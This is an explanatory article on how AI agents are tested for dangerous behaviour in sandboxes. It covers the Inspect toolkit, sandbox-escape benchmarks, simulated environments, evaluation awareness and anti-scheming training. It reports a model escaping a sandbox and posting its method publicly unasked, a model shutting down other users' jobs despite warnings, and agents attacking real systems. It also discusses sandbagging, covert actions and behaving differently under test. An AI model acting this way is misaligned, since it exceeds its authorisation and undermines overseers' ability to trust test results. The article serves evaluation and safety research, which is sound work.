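# Testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour in sandboxes, and deciding what counts as dangerous

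## What a sandbox is, and five things "dangerous" can mean

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous behaviour before release, and some governments have set up institutes that do the same. The testers want to know, for example, whether a model can break into a computer network, and whether it would do so unasked. Testing this on a live network could cause damage, so they carry out the model's actions in a sandbox, a computer environment isolated so that those actions should not affect anything outside it. The results inform decisions about further training, safeguards and who may use the model.

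All of this assumes some definition of "dangerous". People in the field use the word in at least five senses, and the same behaviour in the same test can count as dangerous in one sense and harmless in another.

### Agents, tool calls and isolation

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers add software that lets it work on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model writes a tool call, which is a request to run a command or use a service. The surrounding program runs the command on a computer and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. According to *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests for such agents, this typically continues without user intervention until the task is finished.

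Testers isolate agents because a bad tool call can delete a file or send a message immediately, whereas a chatbot's bad answer is only text until a person acts on it. Security engineers faced the same problem long before AI agents, with software from untrusted sources. The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes several of their definitions. One, from 2000, describes a system in which an untrusted application runs with only essential permissions, usually without access to the file system or the network. With an AI agent, the untrusted part is the commands the model writes, and the model itself can run on a different machine.

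Two common ways to build a sandbox are the container and the virtual machine. They differ in how they handle the kernel, the core of an operating system, which gives programs access to memory, files and devices. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) explains that a container gives each application its own view of the operating system but uses the host computer's kernel. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer. A program called a hypervisor provides virtual processors, memory and devices, and a second operating system runs on them with its own kernel. According to *Containerization*, a glossary page from the training company CyberDefenders, a container takes up megabytes and starts in milliseconds, while a virtual machine takes up gigabytes and starts in tens of seconds. That makes containers attractive for tests that have to be run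 thousands of times. However, containers provide weaker isolation, and the Inspect toolkit from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, offers virtual machines for high-risk tests.

Few sandboxes are completely sealed. An agent may need to download software or query a database, so testers allow certain connections and block the rest. The isolation then depends on which connections they allow and how well the software enforces those limits.

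### Why testers switch safeguards off

Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests and release them with safeguards, meaning filters and monitors that block or flag harmful use. Both make a model's capabilities harder to measure. If a model refuses to attempt a hacking exercise, the tester doesn't learn how well it can hack. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it successfully. A low score may reflect a lack of competence, but it can also result from a refusal, a clumsy prompt or a short time limit.

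Developers therefore try to get the best performance they can. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners, describes how testers did this for one group of tests. They ran several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, and a "helpful-only" version without the harmlessness safeguards. They gave the models tools, rewrote prompts after failures and reported the highest score that any version reached.

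Even a result obtained this way is a lower bound. The outside experts who tested Mythos Preview on hacking tasks found that its performance was still rising when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes more generally that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

### Where sandboxes come in during development

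Developers use sandboxes during training, before anyone runs a formal safety test. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and the developer adjusts it towards whatever earned a high score. Many of those tasks involve tool calls, which a computer has to execute. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment that accompanied the system card, reports that the model's actions in both training and evaluations run inside sandboxes that should have no general access to the company's computing cluster. Anthropic concedes that it may sometimes misconfigure these sandboxes in a way that would let a model as skilled as Mythos Preview escape.

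Between rounds of training, developers test snapshots of a model to decide what to change and who may use it next. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic for the first time held an early version back for 24 hours, while staff ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, before opening it to wide internal use on 24 February 2026. The assessments found no evidence that the model had coherent misaligned goals, meaning aims of its own that it consistently pursued. They also missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic attributes this to such behaviour being rare and tending to occur in very long working sessions, which automated tests imitate poorly.

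Outside testers examine AI systems before release. Those who tested Mythos Preview used simulated company networks, tests of sandbox escape, and capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

### Five meanings of "dangerous"

Most tests of dangerous behaviour start with capability, which is what a model can do when someone gives it a task and as much help as possible. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. A model that knows how to instruct someone in developing a biological weapon but refuses to do so is still dangerous in this sense, because anyone who gets past the refusal can use that knowledge.

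Propensity is how often a model does something, unasked, when it has the chance. To measure it, *PropensityBench* gives agents a task and tools that simulate a dangerous capability, then sends messages that increase the pressure if they fail to complete the task. Because the tools supply the capability, the result reflects the model's choice rather than its skill.

There is some disagreement about whether capability or propensity deserves more attention. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* favours propensity, because limits on ability will hold back dangerous behaviour less and less. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that propensity depends on the conditions in which an agent works, so a measurement can become outdated when those conditions change, and a deployer who cannot predict them has to rely on capability. Both points seem right,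 which would mean that propensity matters more but is harder to measure.

A breach of scope is an action outside what the agent was authorised to do, whether or not it causes harm. When an Anthropic employee asked an early version of Mythos Preview to prepare some code-related material, the model posted it on a public web page against the employee's intent. Evaluators need only the instructions and a record of what the agent did to establish a breach, although vague instructions leave room for argument.

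Actual harm means that somebody is worse off. In another case from the system card, a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, and the model shut down all similar jobs belonging to all users, despite specific warnings to be careful. Harm can also reach outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cyber test in July 2026. If testers count only actual harm as dangerous, they can identify danger only after the event, and a reckless action that happens to hurt nobody passes.

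Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a company that releases a system and thereby accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor will acquire a biological weapon. For harm that a model causes on its own initiative, Anthropic breaks the probability into two parts, because the model must attempt the harmful action and the attempt must succeed. In symbols:

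P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Propensity affects the first factor, and the second depends on capability and on how good the sandbox and monitoring are. A full estimate of risk would also weight the result by how bad the harm would be.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

To act on test results, developers need a limit fixed in advance. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires further safeguards or a halt. Anthropic, for example, has one for models that could speed up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the acceptable probability and size of harm. Koessler and colleagues give examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.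 The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Risk thresholds address what people care about, but setting them requires estimating the risk. Aviation regulators can draw on empirical data and well-understood ways of failing. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, names the lack of such data as a main reason why setting risk thresholds is much harder for AI. It reports that capability thresholds have become the most common type. It also covers compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used in training and serve at best as a first filter, and outcome-based thresholds, which depend on whether the model could uniquely enable a particular intolerable result.

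Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and so find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level would become the capability threshold, and they would use it as the main basis for everyday decisions. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds may tempt companies to produce artificially low risk estimates.

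Capability thresholds have problems too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that they use ability as a proxy for risk and leave out how likely and how severe the harm would be. Many developers also judge a model by marginal risk, which is the risk it adds over a baseline, but they choose different baselines. If the baseline keeps rising, total risk can grow while each comparison looks harmless.

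*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets a sensible standard for risk thresholds: evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a model. Capability thresholds do not automatically meet this standard. Anthropic admits that its capability verdicts increasingly depend on subjective judgement, because Mythos Preview gets close to full marks on many of the objectively scored tests.

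### One episode under five definitions

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed an episode from its behavioural testing of an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the model a secured sandbox computer meant to reach only a few predetermined network services. A simulated user, played by another AI model, told it to try to escape and to find a way to message the researcher running the evaluation. The model gained broad internet access and sent the message, and the researcher learned of this from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model then posted details of its method on several websites that were hard to find but technically public.

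The model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, were on a separate system with stronger protection. Anthropic reports that in this test the model showed no ability to reach them or any internal company systems.

| Meaning of "dangerous" | Escape and message (requested) | Public posting (not requested) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Yes | Adds little, since posting takes no rare skill |
| Propensity | No evidence either way | One instance, which gives no rate |
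| Breach of scope | No, on the most natural reading | Yes |
| Actual harm | None reported | None reported |
| Risk | Evidence that an attempt can succeed | Evidence that the model may go beyond its instructions |

Outside testers found an early snapshot of the model highly capable of escaping sandboxes with known weaknesses or faulty settings. In a harder test, it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The episode therefore shows the model's capability only against this particular sandbox, and a better one might have contained it.

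The system card is slightly ambiguous about scope. It introduces the broad internet access as one of the "additional, more concerning actions", but a later passage says the simulated user explicitly asked for such a bypass. The posting is the clear breach of scope. The editors of the AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue, made the same distinction. Their entry covers the posting and excludes the escape that the model was told to attempt. They counted the posting as an incident although Anthropic had reported no resulting damage, so they were evidently not applying the actual-harm meaning strictly.

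Training records are better evidence of how often a model would escape unasked than a test in which it was told to escape. When Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts, it found the model trying to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeding in about 0.01%. The model used the same technique as in the test, and in every case the company observed, it used the access only to complete its task. These percentages count all episodes, including those where a bypass would have been no use, so the rate among real opportunities is presumably higher. Any measurement of propensity is also less certain because of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic found signs of it inside the model in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests.

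Judging danger by risk gives the least intuitive result. Anthropic considers Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date and also the one that likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk. It compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up far more dangerous climbs. In the formula above, attempts have become rarer, but each one is more likely to succeed and can do more damage. Anthropic rated the overall risk from the model's own misaligned actions "very low, but higher than for previous models". In the system card for the later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it gives the rating as low and refers to its August 2026 Risk Report for the reason, which is greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Neither rating comes with a number, so it is difficult for outsiders to judge whether the change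 was large enough or came soon enough.

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release largely because of a capability, the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and states that its safety policy did not require the decision. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, think policymakers should pay less attention to misuse by criminals and more to the possibility that people lose control of such a model. Anthropic also responded to the model's conduct. It adjusted the training at several points with this episode and similar ones in mind, added targeted tests, and urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse.

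## Building the test environment: the UK institute's Inspect toolkit

What a sandbox test can show depends on how the testers built the sandbox. Many testers use Inspect, an open-source program that UK AISI released in May 2024 for testing AI models and scoring the results. AISI reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has built its own platform on top of Inspect. Apollo Research, which does similar work, dropped its internal software after trying Inspect for three months. Other government institutions also use Inspect.

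### One test run, step by step

AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of Inspect's documentation, gives a very simple test as an example. The model has to say whether the current directory contains a file named "bar.txt". It does, because the testers put one there. The question, the correct answer and the file together make up what Inspect calls a sample. A run goes as follows:

1. Inspect creates a sandbox for the sample and copies the file into it. Each sample gets its own sandbox, so runs cannot interfere with each other.
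2. Inspect sends the question to the model, together with a description of the one tool available, which lists the files in a directory. The model usually runs on its developer's computers, and Inspect contacts it over the internet.
3. The model replies with a tool call, asking for a list of the files.
4. Inspect executes the tool's code outside the sandbox. That code sends a single command into the sandbox, and the command runs there.
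5. The sandbox returns the output, and Inspect adds it to the model's input. If the command fails, the model normally sees the error message and can try again. If the sandbox itself fails, for example because of a network fault, Inspect hides the error from the model and marks the sample as failed.
6. The model answers, and a scorer, which is a piece of code that judges the run, checks whether the answer contains the word "Yes".
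7. Inspect deletes the sandbox.

In longer tests, steps 3 to 5 can repeat hundreds of times, and the scoring is usually more demanding. A model could pass the file test by guessing "Yes" without looking, but guessing doesn't work in a capture-the-flag exercise, where the scorer compares the agent's answer with the hidden text. Scorers can also run commands in the sandbox, for instance to check whether a program the agent wrote works.

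Testers can add a check between steps 3 and 4. AISI's *Extensions*, another page of the documentation, describes "approvers", which are people or programs that can approve a tool call, reject it or pass it to another approver. Asking a person to approve every call would make a long run very slow, so testers can require human approval for certain tools and approve the rest automatically.

### Why Inspect stays outside the sandbox

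In this design, the model, Inspect and the scorer's code all stay outside the sandbox, and only commands and files go in. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* gives security as one reason. The agent cannot start anything in the sandbox directly, because every command has to come from Inspect, and the passwords and keys that Inspect needs can stay out of the agent's reach. METR does the same on its own platform, where a trusted program makes all the calls to the model and the agent's environment never contains the credentials. If the scorer and the correct answers were inside the sandbox, an agent that gained control of it could read the answers or change its own score.

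The separation also lets testers change the agent's tools and permissions, or move a test to a stronger sandbox, without rebuilding everything else.

However, the sandbox contains only the work that tools send into it. A tool's own code runs outside, so a web search tool keeps working even when the testers have cut the sandbox off from the network. AISI expects that agents may in future try to attack Inspect's own code from inside the sandbox, and is working on defences.

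Simple configuration mistakes are a more immediate problem. If testers don't supply settings for a Docker sandbox, Inspect blocks all network access from inside it. If they supply their own settings file, it completely replaces Inspect's defaults, and Docker normally allows outgoing internet connections. Someone who only wanted to change the memory limit could therefore give the agent internet access by accident. AISI warns about this in the documentation. Inspect prevents some other mistakes. For example, it blocks a Docker sandbox from writing to folders on the host computer unless the testers explicitly allow it, because an agent could use such a folder to give later tests more privileges than anyone intended.

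### Docker, Kubernetes and Proxmox

The toolkit that AISI released in August 2025 offers three ways to build the sandbox. Docker, which is common software for running containers, is the easiest to start with. The Docker plugin can run several containers together, such as one for the agent and one for a practice computer that the agent has to attack.

Kubernetes is software for managing containers across a group of computers. The Kubernetes plugin lets testers simulate more complex environments, and it starts and stops containers automatically as demand changes. This is useful for large numbers of runs, but it doesn't make each container better isolated.

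The Proxmox plugin creates virtual machines for high-risk tests. Each has its own kernel, so an agent that takes over one machine's operating system still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host.

Inspect's documentation now lists further options, including cloud services and other kinds of virtual machine. It also lists a "local" setting with no isolation, which is suitable only when Inspect already runs inside a sandbox. AISI advises testers not to rely on limiting the rights of the agent's user account, because a capable model may gain full control of its container anyway.

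### Choosing how much to isolate

AISI published a sandboxing protocol with the toolkit to help testers decide how much isolation they need. The protocol has three axes:

- Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code.
- Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to the computer that runs the sandbox, or damaging it.
- Network isolation controls the model's contact with external systems, including the internet.

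Treating these axes separately makes sense because strength on one doesn't make up for weakness on another. A virtual machine protects the host, but if it has an open internet connection, the agent can attack somebody else's website without escaping the virtual machine. AISI wants the senior person responsible for a test and the technical lead to decide on mitigations case by case.

The table applies the three axes to three common kinds of test. The choices are illustrations and do not come from the protocol.

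| Test | Tooling | Host | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short coding test | Command line and Python, no web search | Docker container | No connection |
| Web-browsing agent | Browser only, no code execution | Virtual machine | Approved websites only |
| Simulated network attack | Command line and hacking tools | Several virtual machines | Private network, no internet |

For the coding test, the container barely reduces realism, since programmers often work in containers themselves. The other two choices reduce it more, because programmers look things up and download software libraries all the time, and this agent can do neither. Testers can install the libraries they expect it to need, but if they forget one, the agent may fail for a reason that has little to do with its ability.

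The web-browsing agent will read pages written by strangers, and some may contain instructions meant to mislead it. This is a reason to run it in a virtual machine, which takes more computing power but changes little for the agent. Removing code execution changes more, because an agent in ordinary use might write a short program to sort through what it finds. The list of approved websites is the most artificial part of the setup. METR lets testers on its platform name the hosts an agent may contact, but links to any other site will fail, and the agent may notice. Some danger also remains, since an approved site may accept comments or orders. Testers could instead put copies of the sites inside the sandbox, but copies go out of date and may not respond as the real sites would.

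The simulated attack is meant to test how well the agent can hack, so restricting its tools would defeat the purpose. Virtual machines suit this test because they behave much like the computers on a real network. The missing internet connection reduces realism the most. Real attackers search for information and download new tools during an attack, so an agent that can't do this may look less capable than it is. A practice network may also lack the employees and security staff of a real company.

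AISI has had to weigh this drawback in its own cyber tests. It gave agents internet access because an attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents used that access against real systems. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cyber tests in response. It resumed most of its evaluations at the start of October 2026, after tightening its controls on internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs the tests.

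### Environments that another model acts out

Some situations are too dangerous or too complicated to build. For example, testers might want to know whether a model working inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. Giving it access to a real company's research would be too dangerous, and building a convincing copy would take a lot of work.

Petri, an open-source tool from October 2025, avoids the problem by having a second model, called the evaluator, act out the environment. The testers give the evaluator a description of the scenario, and it writes the user's messages. When the model under test, called the target, makes a tool call, the evaluator makes up a plausible result. If the target tries to delete a file, for example, the evaluator replies with the text a computer would have produced, and no real file changes. AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists a version of Petri that works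 with Inspect.

The target's tool calls never reach a computer, so they cannot damage one. Testers can also create a new situation by writing a page of text. If the target refuses to cooperate or suspects a test, the evaluator can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach.

The main disadvantage is that the evaluator may simulate the environment unconvincingly. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that the standard version of Petri often produced suspiciously convenient tools, obviously fake results and users who didn't behave like real people. A simulation is also a bad way to measure capability. The evaluator invents the outcome of every action, so a successful attack in the simulation doesn't prove it would work on a real computer. Going back in the conversation also makes the results harder to count.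 If the target mentions being tested in one version of the conversation but not in the next, it isn't obvious how to classify the run. Souly and colleagues therefore reported separate figures for the last version, any version and the average.

They also tried to make the simulation more convincing by studying the tools and requests of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and giving the target similar tools and instructions, so it would act as a version of Claude Code working inside Anthropic. The evaluator still played the user and made up the results of tool calls. The targets were GPT-5 and three Anthropic models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. In each scenario, the target had to help improve, change or monitor an AI model. Souly and colleagues varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the target worked alone, and whether the research would change the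 target itself.

To check how realistic the simulation was, they took records of AISI staff using Claude Code for ordinary work, had a model summarise the tasks, and ran the same tasks in the simulation. They then showed the target models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was more likely to come from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most of the others did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. However, all the real transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each target judged simulated transcripts that it had produced itself. For the other targets, the real and simulated transcripts therefore also came from different models.

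The models were much better at recognising the sabotage scenarios, and often explained that the work was more sensitive than in the real transcripts. Souly and colleagues distinguish between awareness that comes from an unrealistic environment and awareness that comes from the task. A more realistic environment can reduce the first kind, but the second may be unavoidable, because a model that rarely does high-stakes work has good reason to suspect a test when it is given some.

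Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but people who read a sample of them judged the whole sample to be false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with the research, mostly because they objected to its purpose. The early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and in 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. The lack of confirmed sabotage is some evidence that the models had no strong propensity for it. As Souly and colleagues acknowledge, it is weaker evidence about a model that would attempt sabotage only when confident that nobody would catch it.

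### SandboxEscapeBench: can agents break out?

If testers do run commands for real, they need to know whether an agent can escape the sandbox. In March 2026 AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests in which agents try to break out of containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 scenarios, each with a known weakness that the designers planted. Four are in the orchestration layer, which coordinates groups of containers. Eight are in the runtime layer, which creates and runs individual containers, and six are in the kernel.

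To do this safely, Marchand and colleagues run the agent in a container inside a virtual machine. They hide a piece of text in the virtual machine, outside the container, and tell the agent to get out and retrieve it. They don't tell it which weakness to look for. An agent that succeeds is still inside the virtual machine, which has no known weaknesses. This setup adds protection only for the host computer, since the agents have an internet connection.

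In the first round, each model had five attempts at each scenario. In each attempt, it could process up to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, though the paper later gives 56% for Opus 4.5. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18%. Large models did well on scenarios that would take a security professional less than half an hour. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both succeeded 40% of the time on scenarios of medium difficulty, and no model solved any of the hardest ones.

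That last result was out of date within about two months. When Marchand and colleagues tested newer models, Claude Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the agent had crashed it while trying to get out. Some of the improvement over the first round may come from a larger token limit, because the newer models could use 100 million tokens per attempt. In the first round, each tenfold increase in the limit had added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

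These results measure capability, since the agents were instructed to escape, but some may underestimate it. GPT-5.2 scored only 27%, well below the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Another possible explanation, based on their transcripts, is that the model was less willing to do the task. About 46% of its runs contained refusal-like language, and in 92% of its failures it stopped before using up its tokens.

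The scenarios also provide little evidence about well-maintained sandboxes. They rely on weaknesses that careful settings and up-to-date software would remove, and nobody was monitoring the agents. This is consistent with the previous section, where Mythos Preview found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. But proper configuration is difficult even for specialists. While Marchand and colleagues were developing the tests, models found four unintended routes to the hidden text, some through mistakes in the outer virtual machine.

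Marchand and colleagues conclude that developers should treat an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default. They cite the British National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends at least a virtual machine, with a container inside it for further protection. A container alone may still be reasonable for a harmless coding test with no network connection, but it is hard to justify for a model that can solve all 18 scenarios and has a reason to try to escape. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that the institute also keeps a private set of scenarios for its own tests. This seems wise now that a model has solved the whole public set.

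### What an agent learned about its testers

An agent may be able to undermine a test without leaving its sandbox, just by working out where it is. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The researchers put it in a sandbox on AISI's research platform and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. At first they blocked all external network access, leaving only the internal connections the agent needed to reach its language model.

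The agent identified AISI by name from traces in the network settings. It worked out an employee's full name from a username, and identified the cloud provider and hardware. It also obtained a list of more than a thousand models that AISI had adapted for its experiments, and used their names to reconstruct an accurate timeline of the institute's research. The researchers removed clues after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

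The researchers had asked for this investigation, so the experiment shows what an agent can discover, not how often one would go looking. The findings still matter for protecting sensitive information and for the validity of tests. Many tests require the agent to use outside services, and it could pass on sensitive information in its requests, either through its own reasoning or because a web page tricked it. OpenClaw also combined the clues with information it already had about AISI's work and concluded that it was in a sandboxed test. AISI and other researchers have studied how agents may change their behaviour when they detect a test. For instance, an agent could deliberately perform badly to appear less capable, which researchers call sandbagging.

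Removing every identifying detail would protect the employee's name and the research timeline, but AISI points out that an agent can infer from an empty environment that it is in a test. Real workplaces are full of old files, half-finished projects and other people's messages. Testers who want a convincing environment have to put some of this material back, and make sure that none of it is real enough to cause harm if the agent misuses it.

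## Training a fault out and testing again: two experiments

When a sandbox test reveals a fault, the developer usually changes the model and tests it again. A lower failure rate the second time may mean that the fault is gone, or only that the model has become better at passing the test. Researchers tried to distinguish between these explanations in two experiments, one from 2025 and one from 2026.

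### The test-and-adjust loop

Suppose a coding agent sometimes reports that a program passed its tests when the agent never ran them. The developer has to define this fault precisely enough for two graders to agree on it, perhaps as reporting a test result that doesn't appear in the record of the agent's tool calls. The developer then builds environments that provoke the fault, for example by breaking the testing software so that an honest agent has to admit it couldn't run the tests. The developer runs the model in these environments many times to get a baseline rate for the fault.

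The developer can then train the model on examples of honest reports, or use reinforcement learning that gives false reports a low score. Changing the instructions that come with each task is quicker, as is changing the agent's permissions, for instance by having the surrounding program reject any report without a matching test. New permissions make false reporting harder without making the model more honest.

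The developer then measures the rate again in environments not used in training, because the model may have learned only a narrow rule, such as "be honest when the testing software is broken". The developer also checks that the model is still useful, since a model that refuses every task would never file a false report. If the rate is still too high, or the model has become worse at its work, the developer repeats the process.

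### Training two OpenAI models not to act covertly

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an attempt to train out scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), they used covert actions as a proxy, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. This definition concerns propensity, so an action can count as covert without hurting anyone. OpenAI had no evidence that its released models could suddenly start scheming in a significantly harmful way.

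The models were o3 and o4-mini, which write out their reasoning before they act. OpenAI trained them with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to read a written specification and reason about it before acting. The specification prohibited covert actions and required the model to report any violations, and to refuse and alert someone if it couldn't comply. OpenAI hoped that a model that had learned the reasons for a rule would follow it in unfamiliar situations, whereas one that had only been penalised might learn to hide its conduct better.

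For the second round of tests, the researchers used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different people had built these independently of the training tasks, using different methods. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but some rare, serious failures remained.

Deception fell much less, from 31.4% to 14.2%, in an internal OpenAI test based on conversations representative of real use. In these, a model might, for example, claim to have improved a user's code when it hadn't. OpenAI warns against comparing the two reductions directly, because it measured them in different ways, and says it doesn't fully understand why this one was smaller.

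The experiment also tested a fairly easy case. In a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research points out that nobody had instructed or trained these models to resist the anti-scheming training, whereas researchers had done so in earlier work on "sleeper agents". The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the training would work on a model that tries to preserve its faults.

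### Did the models behave better because they suspected a test?

Evaluation awareness may explain part of the fall. To test this, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Removing thoughts about being evaluated made covert actions more common, and inserting such thoughts made them rarer. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves.

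The models' awareness of being tested had also increased during the anti-scheming training. OpenAI concludes that this could explain some of the reduction, and that models might scheme more in realistic situations where they don't suspect a test. The intervention doesn't show how much of the thirtyfold fall came from awareness. The problem would remain without anti-scheming training, since OpenAI also saw awareness rise during ordinary reinforcement learning for capabilities.

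Later research supports the view that models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked questions about where each came from. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more like a test than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model did best among its own. Every model they compared also rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. That makes the results of AISI's Petri study harder to interpret, since all of its real transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

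A model that can recognise a test when someone asks won't necessarily think about it during a task, or act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, treats detecting a test and changing behaviour because of it as separate questions. The evidence on the second is mixed:

- *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5 internally to suppress awareness. In some cases, the model became more likely to take misaligned actions.
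- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues on open-weight reasoning models, where adding or removing spoken awareness had at most small effects on the answers.
- *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who looked for a "compliance gap", roughly a difference in how readily a model complies when it believes it is being observed. Only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1%.

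These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the models were different and the effect may be limited to some of them. A model can also stop mentioning a test in its written reasoning while still recognising it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from real ones in their internal activity. Counting how often a model mentions a test therefore gives only a lower bound on awareness. Even that lower bound can be high, as Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

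### AI agents that run the loop themselves

In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described an experiment in which AI agents carried out most of the loop. They later gave the paper a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten faults that were already widely studied and that a released model could plausibly have:

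| Fault | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's belief instead of sticking to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in data or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Says something it knows is false when under pressure |
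| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a substitute for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. They could see each other's results.

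The agents could adjust the model's weights, teach it to prefer some answers over others, alter its internal activity or change how it chose its words. They could build their own training data or use public datasets, but they couldn't use data from the tests or copy answers from themselves or a stronger model. Another copy of Opus 4.8 had to read and approve the code before each training run. One test for each fault stayed hidden in a separate user account that only the scoring program could read.

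Each fault had three to five visible tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test, which multiplies the shares together and takes the corresponding root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on the third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. The agents therefore have to improve on every test to score above zero.

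According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and mostly improved behaviour in Petri's simulated conversations.

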